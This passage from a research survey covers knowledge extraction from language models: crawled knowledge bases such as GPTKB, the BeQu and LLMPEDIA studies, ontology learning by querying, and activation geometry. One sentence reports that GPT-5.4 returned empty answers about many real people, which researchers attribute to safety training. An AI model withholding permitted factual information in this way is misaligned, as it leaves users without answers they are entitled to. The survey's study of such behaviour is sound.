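Each of the three runs was done only once, from the same seed and in English. GPTKB Studio, a tool that Giordano and colleagues released in November 2026, makes smaller runs easy to repeat. Users can cap the cost, choose a different model for each task, and inspect every decision to merge two names, including the alternatives the model was given. In the largest test, a crawl about Germany starting from Berlin ended after 6.3 days with 223,237 triples.

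Disambiguation was less accurate in these smaller runs, where 78% of a sample of 61 merges were correct. A slider controls how readily the program merges names. The standard setting produced 662 entities on ancient Babylon, while a cautious setting produced 1,104. The apparent breadth of a model's knowledge therefore depends heavily on this setting.

### An audit of GPT-4.1's knowledge

Ghosh and colleagues analysed the 100 million triples from GPT-4.1. Some of what they found would be hard to discover with a fixed set of questions. For example, the years 1753 and 1758 appear far more often than the years around them, because Carl Linnaeus published the works that are the starting points for the scientific names of plants and animals in those years. The triples also cover 1.2 million people. Asking a model for such totals doesn't work. ChatGPT answered that it probably had more information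 about Chinese entities than Canadian ones, but the knowledge base has over three times as many Canadian entities as Chinese ones.

About 75% of the sampled triples were true. Hu and colleagues got the same figure when they checked 100 triples by hand, although they rated 14% false, compared with 19.5% in the automated check. Ghosh and colleagues contrast this with GPT-4.1's score of 90.2% on MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because MMLU is multiple choice, so a model can get some answers right by guessing, and its questions cover standard academic material. The triples cover whatever the model generated, and only 43% of their subjects appear in Wikidata, the large volunteer-maintained knowledge base. Still, the gap shows that a high exam score is a poor guide to how often a model's open-ended statements are true.

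The triples are also often inconsistent. If Ann is Bob's spouse, then Bob is Ann's spouse, but only 16% of the spouse facts and 23% of the sibling facts appeared in both directions. The crawl might have failed to record the other direction, so Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 directly for the missing counterparts of 100 spouse facts. It gave the expected name in 9% of cases, no name in 13%, and a different name in the rest. Some of the original facts were probably false, so some of the different names could have been right, but this is unlikely to explain so many failures. The result fits the reversal curse, a tendency of models that have learned "A is B" to fail on "B is A".

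GPT-4.1 also proposed a taxonomy before it was given any of the knowledge base's contents. Its top-level categories gave science, technology, engineering and mathematics the same rank as the humanities and the arts. In a sample of 1,000 entities, however, 60.0% fell under humanities and 23.8% under arts, but only 0.2% under science and 0.0% under mathematics. Ghosh and colleagues interpret this as a mismatch between how the model organises knowledge and the knowledge it contains.

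A simpler explanation for much of this is that GPTKB follows only named entities, so it collects people, films, companies and villages but skips prime numbers and photosynthesis. A model could know a lot of mathematics without any of it appearing in the crawl. The percentages describe the model's named entities and show that its categories fit them poorly, but they are weak evidence of how much science it knows.

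Consolidation can also create errors that look like the model's own. Merging "founder" with "founder of" made the relation look symmetric, which would mean that companies also found people. In another triple, the "method" of a television series was its number in an online film database. Ghosh and colleagues examined 50 triples that they could not confirm. In 32, the object was wrong, which is probably the model's mistake. Nine had strange relations, probably because of faulty merging, and the other nine had obscure, ambiguous or nonexistent subjects.

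### What models say when asked an open question

*Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) turns open-ended questioning into a benchmark called BeQu. Giordano and Razniewski gathered a Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents on each of 10,000 entities. They prompted 20 models to give all the facts they could about 500 of these entities, and scored the answers on precision (the share of a model's triples that the documents support) and recall (the share of facts from the documents that the model's triples cover).

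Of the 20 models tested, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest recall, 34.9%, but its precision was only 64.0%. GPT-5 Nano had the highest precision, 92.8%, but covered just 8.9% of the facts. GPT-5.4 was in between, with 84.4% precision and 26.4% recall. The tests did not include the GPT-6 series or other recent releases.

The models may have known more of the facts than their low recall suggests. The documents contained an average of 110 facts per entity, while the prompt told models that 5 or 10 triples could be enough for an obscure subject. Asking for more triples raised GPT-5.4's recall only a little, from 20.7% to 27.4%.

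Some models also returned empty lists for entities they had knowledge about, so an empty list is weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge. Claude Opus 4.6 returned an empty list for 90 of the 500 entities with little reasoning but only 15 with a lot of reasoning, and its recall rose from 17.2% to 30.6%. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, far more than for any other kind of entity. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training made it less likely to provide information about individuals.

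The models also made the opposite error, producing claims about entities that do not exist. Giordano and Razniewski made up 100 entities, such as the "Valdora Strait" and a flying public transport system in Milan. GPT-5.4 produced claims for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. A crawl that reaches an invented name can therefore collect invented facts about it.

The benchmark uses a model as its judge. In a check of 200 cases, the judge agreed with people 84% of the time on precision and 75% on recall, so small differences in score between models are weak evidence that one is better.

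Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, had three models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles instead of triples, following links from one article to the next. In a random sample of claims by GPT-5-mini, the evidence supported 68.4%, contradicted 1.2% and was inconclusive for 30.5%. It supported 94.0% of the claims one step from the seed. Six steps away, it supported 56.0% but still contradicted only 1.0%.

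Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the main problem is missing evidence rather than falsehood, which may be too generous to the model. If it invents a detail about an obscure village, probably no website will contradict it. Some of the undecided claims must therefore be false too, so the 1.2% is better read as a minimum error rate. All three models started from Vannevar Bush, yet only 7.3% of subjects appeared in all three encyclopedias. The overlap is low partly because of where each run stopped, since a subject missing from one encyclopedia may only have been further down the queue.

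GPTKB and LLMPEDIA follow named things, which leaves out most general concepts and methods. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Knowledge Boundary*, cover these by having a program question a model about a field such as deep learning until it runs dry. They compared four strategies:

- keep asking "What else?"
- have the model look for gaps in its earlier answers
- have it divide the field into ever smaller subfields and question it about each one
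- have it answer as several different experts.

Dividing the field worked best, and larger models in the same family yielded more. The program stops after 15 rounds, or earlier if a round adds fewer than three new items, increases the collection by less than 1%, or consists of more than 90% repeats. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting boundary depends on the procedure and is not a fixed property of the model. They define accuracy as the share of items that another model accepts as real content about the field rather than filler. This does not check the items against outside evidence, so a well-phrased falsehood could pass.

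### Do the runs end, and do they agree?

None of the large GPTKB runs ended because the model stopped producing anything new. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* tested whether a crawl can end on its own by using narrow topics: ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory*, and the DAX 40, an index of German shares. With GPT-4.1-mini and English prompts, all 30 runs ended on their own. A run on Babylon took about three hours and found about 1,670 entities. Starting from different seeds made almost no difference.

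The Babylon crawl ended in seven of ten languages. In Italian, German and French, it was still running after 96 hours, as the model kept producing variants such as "government of Elam" and "government of Elam during the Babylonian period".

Whether the run finished also depended on the model. Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-120b finished in about an hour, but Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and Teuken 7B did not finish within 96 hours. By then Llama 4 Scout had listed 440,000 entities, including the Central Bank of Iraq, founded in 1947. Teuken got stuck repeatedly adding the syllable "mu" to a king's name.

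A crawl of one model on one topic may or may not end. When Giordano and colleagues used GPTKB Studio to test gpt-oss-120b on Babylon, the model was still producing new entities after six hours, with and without disambiguation. Whether a crawl ends therefore depends on the details of the procedure as well as the model, and a crawl that continues indefinitely is not evidence that the model's knowledge is unlimited.

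Repeated runs produced similar numbers of entities but agreed less well on which ones. About a third of the combined names from two Babylon runs appeared word for word in both. Because the runs were similar in size, about half of each run's names also appeared in the other. Allowing for differences in wording raised this share only to 58.3%. In one pair of runs, 1,060 names were unique to the first, and only 152 of them had a near-synonym in the second.

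The study also reports an average similarity of 0.89 between each name and its closest counterpart in the other run, compared with 0.44 for unrelated topics. This shows that the runs covered the same topics, but they may not have found the same things, because the names of two different Babylonian kings can also be similar in meaning.

Many of the differences between runs come from missing links. If a king is missing from one run, that run may never reach the people and places that only his triples would have led to. Well-known entities were more stable, with an overlap in exact names of 0.51 for the most popular quarter, compared with 0.22 for entities absent from Wikidata. The overlap was also greater for the DAX 40, at 0.51 for all entities.

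Combining runs made the results more consistent. When the researchers kept only the entities that appeared in all three runs of a group and then compared groups, the share with a close match rose from 58.3% to 75%. For their final knowledge bases, they kept triples that appeared in at least three of ten runs. How often a triple recurs could also give a rough measure of the model's confidence in it.

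### A twin of the model?

*Epistemic Twins* (2026) proposes building knowledge bases like these as readable approximations of language models. People who use benchmarks or study a model's internals usually have to know what they are looking for, but with an epistemic twin they could browse and search the model's factual beliefs without starting from a hypothesis. Giordano and colleagues mention a proposal that developers should eventually publish such a twin with every model, as they now publish model cards, short documents about a model's uses and limits.

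The audit of GPT-4.1 supports the claim about searching without a hypothesis. It is much less certain whether the knowledge bases are close enough to the models to count as twins.

One reason for doubt is that different prompts give different twins. In the BeQu tests, asking Llama 4 Scout first for relevant relations and then for their objects, as LMCRAWL does, raised its combined score for precision and recall from 0.114 to 0.198. Restricting GPT-5.4 to a fixed list of relations reduced its recall to 11.7%. Even the same prompt can give different results. When Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times, 52 answers had about 21 triples and 32 had about 38.

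A materialized knowledge base is better understood as a sample of a model's outputs than as a lower bound on what the model knows, which is how Hu and colleagues describe the triples. The triples certainly omit a lot. The crawls of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 stopped after ten layers, while the Babylon crawls needed about twenty to finish, so the large crawls probably did not exhaust any subject of that size. But a lower bound would contain only things the model knows, and some triples are false or about things that don't exist. For example, GPT-4o-mini kept extending a series of numbered characters such as "Agent 71" and "Agent 72". The model may not have had any belief about Agent 72 until it was prompted for one.

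Most of the checks also test whether the triples are true, but a twin has to match the model. A more direct test would be to take triples from the knowledge base, ask the model about each one in several other ways, and count how often its answers agreed. The questions about missing spouses come close to this, and the model did badly on them.

An auditor can also mistake faulty merges for the model's own inconsistencies. GPTKB 2.0 and GPTKB Studio make faulty merges easier to spot because they store the candidates and context behind each merge. With the earlier versions, an auditor would have to go back to the model's original answers.

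Even a perfect set of triples would leave out most of a model's epistemic structure. Abe and Bob had the same beliefs about dolphins for different reasons, but their twins would be identical. One group, based mainly in Dresden, built GPTKB, carried out the audits and proposed the twins, so independent work would also help.

### Do models represent entities?

Hu and colleagues state that GPTKB 2.0 needs so much disambiguation because language models natively have no representation of entities. They say this is because models learn from text, where the city and the film are both just "Munich", without the identifiers that a knowledge base would use.

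This is right about the training data and the output. A model that writes "Munich" doesn't attach E21335 or E854833 to the word, so a program that collects its answers has to work out which entity the word refers to. But something inside the model may still correspond to the film. A child also learns the names of people and places without identifiers, and can still tell apart two people called Anna.

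GPTKB 2.0 provides some evidence against the stronger claim. Given a single triple as context and a list of candidates, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 each made the right decision in 99 of 100 test cases, so they must have been able to use information that separates one Munich from the other. They may not have a lasting representation of each, though, because they could work out the difference from the context each time. Evidence from inside models also counts against the claim. In the small transformers that Ravfogel and colleagues trained, each subject's vector already contained its attributes, and other researchers have found features in larger models that respond to whether the model recognises a name.

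Hu and colleagues did not examine any activations, so their results can't settle the question, but an intervention could. Researchers could change the model's activations at "Munich" in a sentence about Spielberg so that the model gives a different year for the film. They could then apply the same change where the text says only "Spielberg's film about the aftermath of the 1972 Olympics attack". If the year changed there too, while facts about the city stayed the same, the model would have something that works like an identifier for the film. If the change worked only for the name, Hu and colleagues would be closer to the truth.

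## Recovering classes and logical axioms by questioning

Most of the triples in GPTKB are facts about individual things such as people, films and cities. Even a complete list of such facts would not be an ontology, because an ontology also needs general statements, called axioms, that apply to things nobody has listed. If a knowledge base records that 500 named dolphins are mammals, a program still can't conclude that the 501st is one unless the knowledge base also states that every dolphin is a mammal. This axiom describes a relation between two classes that logicians call subsumption. Other axioms, such as "every mammal breathes air", go beyond a taxonomy.

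### Axioms in the logic EL

Ontology engineers write axioms in formal languages known as description logics. EL is one of the simpler ones, and many medical ontologies use it. Its axioms have the form C ⊑ D, which means that every C is a D. C and D can be plain names or longer expressions that use ⊓ ("and") and ∃ ("some"):

- Dolphin ⊑ Cetacean: every dolphin is a cetacean.
- Mammal ⊑ Animal ⊓ ∃breathes.Air: every mammal is an animal that breathes air.
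- Animal ⊓ ∃eats.Meat ⊑ Carnivore: every animal that eats some meat is a carnivore.

An ontology entails an axiom if the axiom holds in every possible situation in which the ontology's own axioms hold. The first two axioms above, together with Cetacean ⊑ Mammal, entail Dolphin ⊑ ∃breathes.Air, meaning that every dolphin breathes air. Reasoning programs can work out such consequences quickly, even for large ontologies.

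EL gains this speed by limiting what it can express. It has no symbol for "not", so it can't state that nothing is both a mammal and a fish. If a language model puts dolphins in both classes, its answers are still consistent in EL.

### Learning from a perfect teacher

Konev, Lutz and colleagues (2017), in *Exact Learning of Lightweight Description Logic Ontologies*, studied how many questions it takes to recover a whole ontology. They used exact learning, a framework that Dana Angluin introduced in the 1980s. In their version, a domain expert knows the subject perfectly but can't write an ontology. An engineer can write one, but knows only the names of the classes and relations. The engineer can ask two kinds of question:

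- A membership query asks whether a particular axiom is true, such as "Is every dolphin a mammal?"
- An equivalence query presents the engineer's whole draft and asks whether it is equivalent to the expert's ontology. If not, the expert gives a counterexample, which is an axiom that follows from one of them but not from the other.

Konev and colleagues asked when polynomially many queries are enough, meaning that the number of queries grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the ontology and the counterexamples. They proved that no method can guarantee this for EL as a whole, even for ontologies without circular definitions. It is possible if every axiom has a plain name on the right, like the carnivore axiom, or if every axiom has one on the left, like the mammal axiom. The difficulty comes from mixing complex expressions on both sides of an ontology's axioms. For ontologies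 with plain names on the right, they also showed that both kinds of query are needed.

All these results assume an expert who answers truthfully from one fixed ontology.

### A language model in the teacher's place

ExactLearner is a tool that learns EL ontologies from a program that consults a stored ontology. In 2025, Magnini, Squarcialupi and colleagues replaced that program with a language model in *Actively Learning EL Terminologies from Large Language Models* and called the result ExactLearner+LLM. The user supplies the names, and the tool turns each axiom it checks into a question, such as "Can Mammal be considered a subcategory of something that breathes Air?" Some models tended to answer "true" to long questions, so the tool leaves out redundant classes and splits long questions where it can.

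Equivalence queries are harder to pose to a language model, so the tool approximates them. It generates random axioms, asks the model about each one, and checks whether the model's answers match the draft. It uses any mismatch as a counterexample.

Suppose the names are Dolphin, Cetacean, Mammal, Air and the relation "breathes". A shortened run might go like this:

1. The tool asks whether Dolphin is a subcategory of Cetacean. The model answers yes, and the tool adds Dolphin ⊑ Cetacean to its draft.
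2. It asks whether Cetacean is a subcategory of Mammal. The model answers yes again, and the draft now entails Dolphin ⊑ Mammal as well.
3. It asks whether Mammal is a subcategory of Cetacean. The model answers no, so the draft stays as it is. (A full run would cover every pair of class names in both directions.)
4. It tests the draft on random axioms, including Dolphin ⊑ ∃breathes.Air. The model accepts this one, but the draft does not entail it, so the tool has a counterexample.
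5. It looks for a more informative axiom behind the counterexample and asks whether Mammal is a subcategory of something that breathes air. The model answers yes. The tool adds Mammal ⊑ ∃breathes.Air, which also explains the answer about dolphins.

If the draft then agrees with the model on a new random sample, the run ends.

The size of the sample comes from a standard result in learning theory:

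sample size ≥ ln(|H| ÷ δ) ÷ ε

Here |H| is the number of ontologies the tool chooses among, ε is the share of errors it tolerates, and δ is the risk of exceeding that share. Magnini and colleagues set ε to 0.2 and δ to 0.1. One of their test ontologies, Animals, has 12 axioms, and its vocabulary allows 6,936 axioms of the simplest forms. This gives about 6,936¹² candidate ontologies and a sample of 542 questions. A draft that passes then has at least a 90% chance of being wrong about at most 20% of such axioms.

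This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because most possible axioms are false. The published scores imply that only about 6% of the candidate axioms follow from the Animals ontology. An empty draft would be wrong about only those 6%, which is well within the tolerance. In practice the tool does much better, because it continues until its draft agrees with the whole sample.

### Results on small ontologies

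Before building the full tool, Magnini, Ozaki and Squarcialupi tested how five models answered membership queries (*Actively Learning Ontologies from LLMs*, 2024). They used five small published ontologies, about animals, universities, family generations, football and cells. A reasoning program derived all 106 axioms that these entailed, and the researchers asked each model whether each one was true. They counted an answer as inconsistent if the model did not accept an axiom that followed from others it had accepted. In a separate test, they asked about every pair of class names and measured precision, the share of "true" answers that matched the ontology.

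| Model | Axioms accepted, out of 106 | Inconsistent answers | Precision, averaged over the ontologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 56 | 4 | 56% |
| Mixtral 47B | 74 | 0 | 49% |
| Llama 2 7B | 104 | 1 | 21% |
| Llama 2 13B | 92 | 6 | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 93 | 0 | 37% |

Llama 2 7B scores very well in the first two columns because it answered "true" to almost everything. EL has no "not", so a model that accepts every axiom is consistent. The number of inconsistent answers is therefore of little use unless the researchers also ask about false axioms.

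The 2025 study ran the full tool with four open models and compared the resulting ontologies with the published ones. The F1 scores below combine precision with recall (the share of the published ontology's axioms that the tool recovered), and a perfect match scores 1. The last column gives the scores when a program with the published ontology answered the membership queries.

| Ontology | Language models | Perfect teacher |
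|---|---|---|
| Football | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Generations | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| Animals | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| University | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Cell | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Parts of GALEN, a medical ontology | 0.25–0.43 | 0.96–1.00 |

The perfect teacher's scores show that the learning procedure works, so most of the loss comes from the models' answers. Bigger models did not reliably score higher. Averaged over the five small ontologies, Mistral 7B scored 0.49 and the much larger Mixtral 0.44, while the two Llama models scored just over 0.3. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and current ones would probably do better. Axioms between plain names were much easier to recover than axioms with ∃.

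The wording of the questions mattered even more than the model. With questions in ordinary English, Mixtral reached 0.78 on Animals, the best result for that ontology, with 69% precision and 89% recall. With questions in a formal ontology syntax, its precision fell to 16%. When Magnini and colleagues added instructions to the English questions, including one to answer "false" if unsure, precision rose to 100% and recall fell to 23%. The same weights produced three very different ontologies, and an auditor would need a reason to attribute one of them to the model rather than the others.

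The scores also measure agreement with a human engineer's ontology, which is not the same as truth or fidelity. The tool learned from Mistral's answers that every carnivore is a mammal, which is false. It also learned that every carnivore eats some animal. Magnini and colleagues consider this true, but it counted as an error because the published ontology does not entail it.

### When the answers fit no ontology

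Suppose a model accepts Dolphin ⊑ Cetacean and Cetacean ⊑ Mammal but rejects Dolphin ⊑ Mammal. No EL ontology matches all three answers, so the tool treats the last axiom as true despite the model's answer. Models can also give a different answer when asked the same question again, so the tool stores the first answer to each question and reuses it.

These rules always give the tool something definite to work with, but they can spread mistakes. The logical repair only changes "no" to "yes". If a model wrongly accepts Cetacean ⊑ Fish, the tool classifies every kind of cetacean as a fish, even where the model correctly answered "no".

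They also change what the guarantees mean. The theorems about exact learning describe how quickly a learner finds the ontology behind the teacher's answers, which assumes that one exists. If none does, the sampling guarantee applies at best to a tidied-up version of the answers, not to what the model would say if asked directly. Ozaki's *Actively Learning from Machine Learning Models with Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) describes the same problem in earlier work on recurrent neural networks, whose answers did not always fit the type of language that the learning algorithm assumed. Ozaki also notes that researchers who extracted if–then rules from language models reworked the theory so that it doesn't assume any set of such rules fits the answers, so the problem may be solvable for ontologies too.

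Overruling the model is sensible for someone who only wants a usable ontology. But an auditor loses information, because the rejected answers may be the most interesting ones. The tool could list them alongside the ontology.

### Growing a hierarchy from one word

Exact learning needs a list of names in advance. In 2023, Funk, Hosemann and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Ontology Construction with Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 supply the names as well. Like a GPTKB crawl, their program starts from a single seed, but it follows subclasses instead of facts. For each class, it does the following:

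1. It asks whether the class has any generally accepted subcategories.
2. If so, it asks for a list. To find less obvious subcategories, it samples the first token of the answer 100 times and requests a separate list for each token that comes up often enough.
3. It asks for a short description of each new class.
4. It checks each one with further questions, such as whether it is a subcategory, an individual example or merely a part.
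5. It places the new class in the hierarchy by asking how it relates to the classes already there.

Without such checks, the program drifted off topic, going from trees to apples to iPads and from drinks to water to rivers. It also kept adding adjectives until it produced categories such as "Underwater Resource Management Games". The finished hierarchies ranged from 24 classes of goats, which cost $0.11, to 1,385 classes of plants, which cost $12.45. Funk and colleagues judged them "quite reasonable", but only by looking through them. The goat hierarchy listed Nigerian Dwarf and Dwarf Nigerian as different breeds and left out the Nubian, a common milk goat.

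The answers were not always transitive. GPT-3.5 classed hospitals as healthcare facilities and healthcare facilities as commercial buildings, but denied that hospitals were commercial buildings. It also classed iced coffee as coffee and coffee as a hot beverage. Funk and colleagues suggest that the vagueness of language may be the reason, and many people would probably give the same answers about coffee. Like the rule that mammals don't lay eggs, "coffee is a hot beverage" causes a contradiction only if it allows no exceptions. The program assumed transitivity anyway, because there would be no hierarchy without it.

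### Repairing a model with two rules

In October 2025, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evontree*, used gaps of this kind to improve a model. They questioned Llama 3 8B about 15 broad biomedical concepts, such as cells, viruses and hormones, and collected 58,309 subclass triples and 95,814 synonym triples. They then measured how firmly the model accepted each one:

ConfirmValue = ± 1 ÷ min(PPL_true, PPL_false)

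PPL_true and PPL_false are the perplexities of the answers "True" and "False". An answer's perplexity is lower when the model gives it a higher probability, and a perplexity of 1 means a probability of 1. The sign is positive if "True" has the lower perplexity. If "True" has a perplexity of 1.25 and "False" has a perplexity of 5, the value is 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8. Tu and colleagues treated the model as accepting the triple only if it passed a threshold on four wordings of a subclass question, or five for a synonym.

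Two rules then show what else the model ought to accept:

- If x is a synonym of y, and y is a subclass of z, then x is a subclass of z.
- If x is a subclass of y, and y is a subclass of z, then x is a subclass of z.

Tu and colleagues used the synonym rule to select reliable triples, keeping a subclass triple only if it belonged to a triangle of accepted triples that supported one another. They then applied the second rule to these triples and looked for conclusions that the model did not firmly accept. In one of their examples, skeletal muscle fibres are myocytes and myocytes are cells, but the model's support for "skeletal muscle fibres are cells" was weak. They found 1,396 such gaps, used them as hints while the model answered questions about the concepts, and then trained the model on those answers.

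The best version raised the average score on three medical question sets from 57.9% to 61.0%. For Med42-v2, which already had medical training, the average rose from 63.5% to 67.2%. The ontology probably accounts for only part of the gain. In one comparison, Llama 3 improved to 60.0% with the hints and to 59.4% when it trained on its own answers to the same questions without the hints. Training it directly on questions and answers about the missing triples lowered its score to 56.1%.

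Two other language models judged 75% of the gap triples correct, compared with 48% of the original subclass triples. The rules clearly help to find better triples, but a quarter of the facts used to fill the gaps may still have been wrong. These repairs, like those in ExactLearner+LLM, can only add a missing "yes". The exam scores also don't show whether the model now accepts the triples it used to doubt, or whether it has changed its other beliefs to match.

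### Music genres in eight dimensions

Not all structure fits into classes and axioms. *Vector Ontologies as an LLM world view extraction method* (2025) represents each concept as a point in a space with meaningful dimensions. Rothenfusser and Blando asked GPT-4o-mini to place 50 music genres on eight scales that Spotify uses to describe songs: danceability, energy, speechiness, acousticness, instrumentalness, liveness, valence (how cheerful a song sounds) and tempo. Each scale had six steps, which gave about 1.7 million possible positions. They worded the request for each genre in 47 ways, such as "Play me jazz songs" and "I'm in the mood for jazz music".

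The 47 phrasings produced an average of only 12.5 different positions per genre. On scales from 0 to 1, the positions lay on average 0.16 from the genre's centre, compared with 0.77 for random points. Rothenfusser and Blando compared these centres with data on about 15 million songs from Spotify. The model was much more consistent than accurate, because its centre for a genre lay on average 0.46 from Spotify's, compared with 0.66 for randomly matched centres.

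The agreement with Spotify shows that GPT-4o-mini encodes some information about how genres sound and can express it as numbers. It doesn't show that the model organises music along these eight dimensions, because the researchers chose the dimensions and named them in the prompt. The model would presumably give fairly consistent ratings even for an irrelevant dimension such as saltiness. The prompt also included the boundaries between the six steps, taken from the Spotify data, so the model had Spotify's definitions of high and low. The Spotify data is itself an imperfect standard, because its genre labels apply to artists, not songs.

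Rothenfusser and Blando acknowledge that asking a model for positions is a very indirect way to study its internal picture of the world. A more informative experiment would derive the dimensions from the model's answers.

### Dimensions from judgements of similarity

Psychologists can study how people classify objects by showing them three at a time and asking which is the odd one out. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains why the third object matters. Tomato and milk go together as food when the third object is a table, but milk may pair with wine when the third object is wine. Someone who sees a dolphin, a shark and a cow can remove the cow because it lives on land or the shark because it isn't a mammal. From many such choices, a statistical method can work out which properties people rely on, without anyone naming the properties in advance.

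Du and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) gave this task to language models. According to a summary in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), they analysed 4.7 million judgements about 1,854 objects from people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also accepts images. For each of the three, they found 66 stable dimensions that predicted the choices. Many dimensions were easy to interpret, such as "animal-related" or "fine-grained pattern". The models' dimensions resembled the human ones and matched patterns of activity in human brain regions that respond to particular categories.

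An earlier experiment by Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, gives a reason for caution. It used three separate tasks to measure how similar people find 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. Participants listed features of each item, chose which of two items was more like a third, and rated the similarity of pairs from 1 to 7. Each task gives a map of how close the concepts are to one another. The human maps agreed closely, with distances in one map accounting for 72% to 96% of the variation in another, even though the features came from Dutch speakers in Belgium and the other answers from English speakers in the United States.

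Suresh and colleagues gave GPT-3 all three tasks and gave two FLAN models the last two. Each map was fairly similar to its human counterpart, but the maps from a single model agreed with one another less than the human maps did. The structure recovered from a model seemed to depend partly on the task.

The two findings are compatible, because Du and colleagues found dimensions that were stable within one task, while Suresh and colleagues found that structure changed between tasks. A model could consistently use certain dimensions to answer odd-one-out questions but make little use of them when it lists features or draws inferences. The obvious next step is to give a current model several tasks and check whether the same dimensions predict its answers in all of them.

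*Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) uses dimensions derived from human behaviour to make models that process images and text more human-like. This could produce more useful models, but it would make them worse evidence about what ordinary training teaches, because a model that has learned to match human dimensions can be expected to show them in its answers.

Dimensions are also not axioms. Even if dolphins score high on both an animal dimension and a sea dimension, a reasoning program cannot conclude from those scores that every dolphin is an animal.

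### Are the models reciting published ontologies?

Ontologies are usually public, so a model may have been trained on the one researchers are trying to recover from it. If so, its correct answers would reveal little about how it organises what it has learned from other text.

In *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*, Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues (2026) tested for memorisation using identifiers. In the Gene Ontology, for example, "kidney development" has the identifier GO:0001822. Nobody can work out the number from the name, so a model that gives it correctly must have memorised it. GPT-4, the best of the four models they tested, correctly gave 37.5% of the codes in a large sample from ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. It correctly gave 12.7% of the identifiers in the Gene Ontology, but only 1.3% in Uberon, an ontology of anatomy, and 0.7% in a sample from Wikidata.

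The identifiers that models got right were mostly those that appear often on the web. Bombieri and colleagues divided the Gene Ontology's concepts into 50 groups by the number of web pages that mention both a concept's name and its identifier. Across the groups, this number had a 0.98 correlation with GPT-4's accuracy. GPT-4 got every identifier right in some of the groups with the most pages. Bombieri and colleagues conclude that the models learned identifiers mainly from other texts that mention them rather than from the ontology files.

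This makes it unlikely that these models could recite a large ontology in full. They might still be able to recite its class structure, which Bombieri and colleagues did not test. A sentence such as "dolphins are mammals" is far easier to remember than a seven-digit number and appears in many more places. The ontologies in the ExactLearner experiments are also tiny and available online. Many of the inferred axioms are common knowledge that appears in other texts, although Magnini and colleagues argued in 2024 that models were unlikely to have seen them because the ontology files do not contain them explicitly.

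Paulheim, in *Towards Evaluating Knowledge Graph Construction and Ontology Learning with LLMs* (2025), proposes using each test ontology only once. One language model writes a new ontology, other models try to reconstruct it from its list of classes, and nobody uses it for testing again. Paulheim tried this with two well-known teaching examples, the Pizza and Wine ontologies. A model called Gemma wrote three new versions of each, along with ontologies of related subjects such as sushi and gin. The table gives F1 scores for reconstructing the subclass axioms:

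| | Llama 70B | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Original Pizza | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| New pizza ontologies | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Pasta, curry and sushi | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Original Wine | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| New wine ontologies | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Beer, whiskey and gin | 0.50 | 0.54 |

In three of the four comparisons, the models did worse on the original ontologies than on new ones on the same subject, which suggests that they did not rely mainly on memory. Llama was better than Mistral on both originals but worse on the new versions, which may mean that it relied more on memory. Both results are weak evidence, because each group had only three new ontologies and scores varied widely among them. Llama's scores on the new pizza ontologies alone ranged from 0.42 to 0.95.

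Paulheim suggests that the new ontologies may be easier because language models represent a subject in similar ways, while the people who wrote the originals included more unusual cases. Paulheim's method prevents models from reciting the answers, but if this explanation is right, it also rewards them for answering like the model that wrote the test. Experts could avoid both problems by writing ontologies of familiar subjects and keeping them unpublished until the test is over. This would be slower and more expensive, but a few small ontologies would be enough to check whether scores on the public ones can be trusted.

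## Concept hierarchies in the geometry of activations

Questioning a model produces different ontologies depending on how the questions are worded. Activations provide another kind of evidence. Researchers take a hierarchy that people already use, such as the classes of animals or the countries of each continent, and test whether a model's activations reflect it. They then intervene on the activations to find out whether the model relies on the hierarchy.

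### Concepts as directions

Most of these tests assume the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activation space. In the standard example, the step from "man" to "woman" points in roughly the same direction as the step from "king" to "queen". If a model has such a direction, adding it to the activations for a text about a king should make the model write about a queen and change nothing else.

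*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extended the hypothesis from such contrasts to class hierarchies. The paper studied the last step of a language model, which compares a vector for the text so far with an output vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each token's score is the dot product of the two vectors, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. Tokens with higher scores get higher probabilities, and the odds between two tokens depend only on the difference between their scores.

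Park and colleagues require that adding the vector for "animal" to the text's vector make animal words more likely without affecting other distinctions, including the odds between different kinds of animal. A vector that also raised the odds of mammal words relative to bird words would represent a mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

Two dimensions are enough to show what follows from this. Suppose the vector for the concept animal is (2, 0), and three words have these output vectors:

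- "eagle": (2, 1)
- "dog": (2, −1)
- "rock": (0, 0)

Adding the animal vector raises the score of "eagle" by 2 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 4. It also raises the score of "dog" by 4 but leaves the score of "rock" unchanged. Words for animals become more likely, and the odds of "eagle" relative to "dog" stay the same. If the vector for birds is (2, 1), the step from animal to bird is (0, 1), which is orthogonal (at right angles) to the animal vector.

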